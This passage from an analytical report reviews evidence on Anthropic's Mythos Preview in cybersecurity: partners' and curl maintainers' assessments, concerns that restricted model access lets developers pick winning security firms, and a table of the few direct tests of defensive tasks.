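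Partners were mostly positive about Mythos. Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers, though the model had not found entirely new kinds of flaws. Palo Alto Networks said frontier models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Because that praise covers several companies' models, it is useful evidence of a benefit from AI, but one that is harder to attribute to Mythos in particular.

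The clearest doubts came from the maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily audited open-source projects. They had reportedly used several AI scanners already, and an early Mythos scan produced one low-severity flaw and four false positives. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools. AISLE, a startup, claimed that small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognizing a flaw in a selected piece of code is much easier than finding it among millions of lines, so AISLE's result only partly weakens Anthropic's claim.

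Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this work were probably fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity. These could help defenders more than a longer list of flaws would, because each false alarm takes up some of maintainers' scarce time. How much time they would save is uncertain, though, because most of the later reports that curl's maintainer analyzed were not vulnerabilities.

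Other practitioners worried about what happens after a company installs such a tool. Jowers (2026), in *Mythos or mirage*, a post for the consultancy Airbus Protect, warned that Mythos Preview would bring "significant operational liabilities" as well as new abilities. AISI's later incident with Mythos 5 makes this warning look more reasonable, though a consultancy that advises on security benefits when new tools seem hard to manage.

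#### The charge that developers choose the winners

Axios described Anthropic and OpenAI as "kingmakers" because their access decisions could determine which security companies succeed. Security companies had largely competed on talent, data and infrastructure, but access to models had become another advantage. Both developers were considering going public at the time, which gave them another reason to earn revenue from restricted models.

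The charge is strongest for companies that sell penetration testing, because their work depends on developing exploits, the task at which Mythos had its clearest lead. A firm with access could outperform an equally skilled competitor without it, and the competitor could not catch up by hiring better staff. Lacking access was less of a disadvantage for companies that mainly search for flaws, because older models were already good at that.

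Anthropic and OpenAI defend restricted access as a way to keep dangerous capabilities from attackers. A small firm can now apply without waiting for an invitation, which answers part of the criticism. But each developer still sets its own criteria and decides who meets them, and neither offers an independent appeal.

The advantage may also be temporary, since open-weight models could provide similar capabilities within months. But a security company can win a multiyear contract in that time. Axios suggested watching whether companies with access make discoveries and build products that others can't match. Researchers could check this by comparing the flaws credited to companies with access and to similar companies without it, before and after April 2026.

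### How many reviewers tested defense directly

Reviewers who tested or compared the models agree that the models' attack skills are real and growing quickly. Those who examined the companies' policies agree that outsiders rely too heavily on what developers choose to disclose. Reviewers disagree about whether Anthropic's revised policy is an improvement, how much better Mythos is than older models at finding flaws, and whether OpenAI's embedded assessors have enough access.

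None of the document reviews or embedded assessments described here directly tests a defensive benefit. Outsiders, including security companies and independent programmers, have run a handful of direct tests of defensive tasks.

| Defensive task | Who tested it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Finding mistakes in a cloud platform's settings | AISI's engineers | One expert organization and its own platform |
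| Writing rules to detect attackers | Microsoft, with CTI-REALM | Microsoft was a partner, and the result was for an early version of Mythos |
| Fixing 200 known vulnerabilities | Endor Labs | Measured the quality of code, not whether anyone installed it |
| Patching six complex flaws | Mierczuk and colleagues | Few flaws, chosen for their difficulty |
| Finding nine flaws that Mythos had already found | An independent programmer | Could not reveal flaws that Mythos had missed |

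All five tested whether a model could do a task. None compared security teams that had Mythos or Astra with similar teams that didn't, or measured whether teams with access suffered fewer successful attacks.
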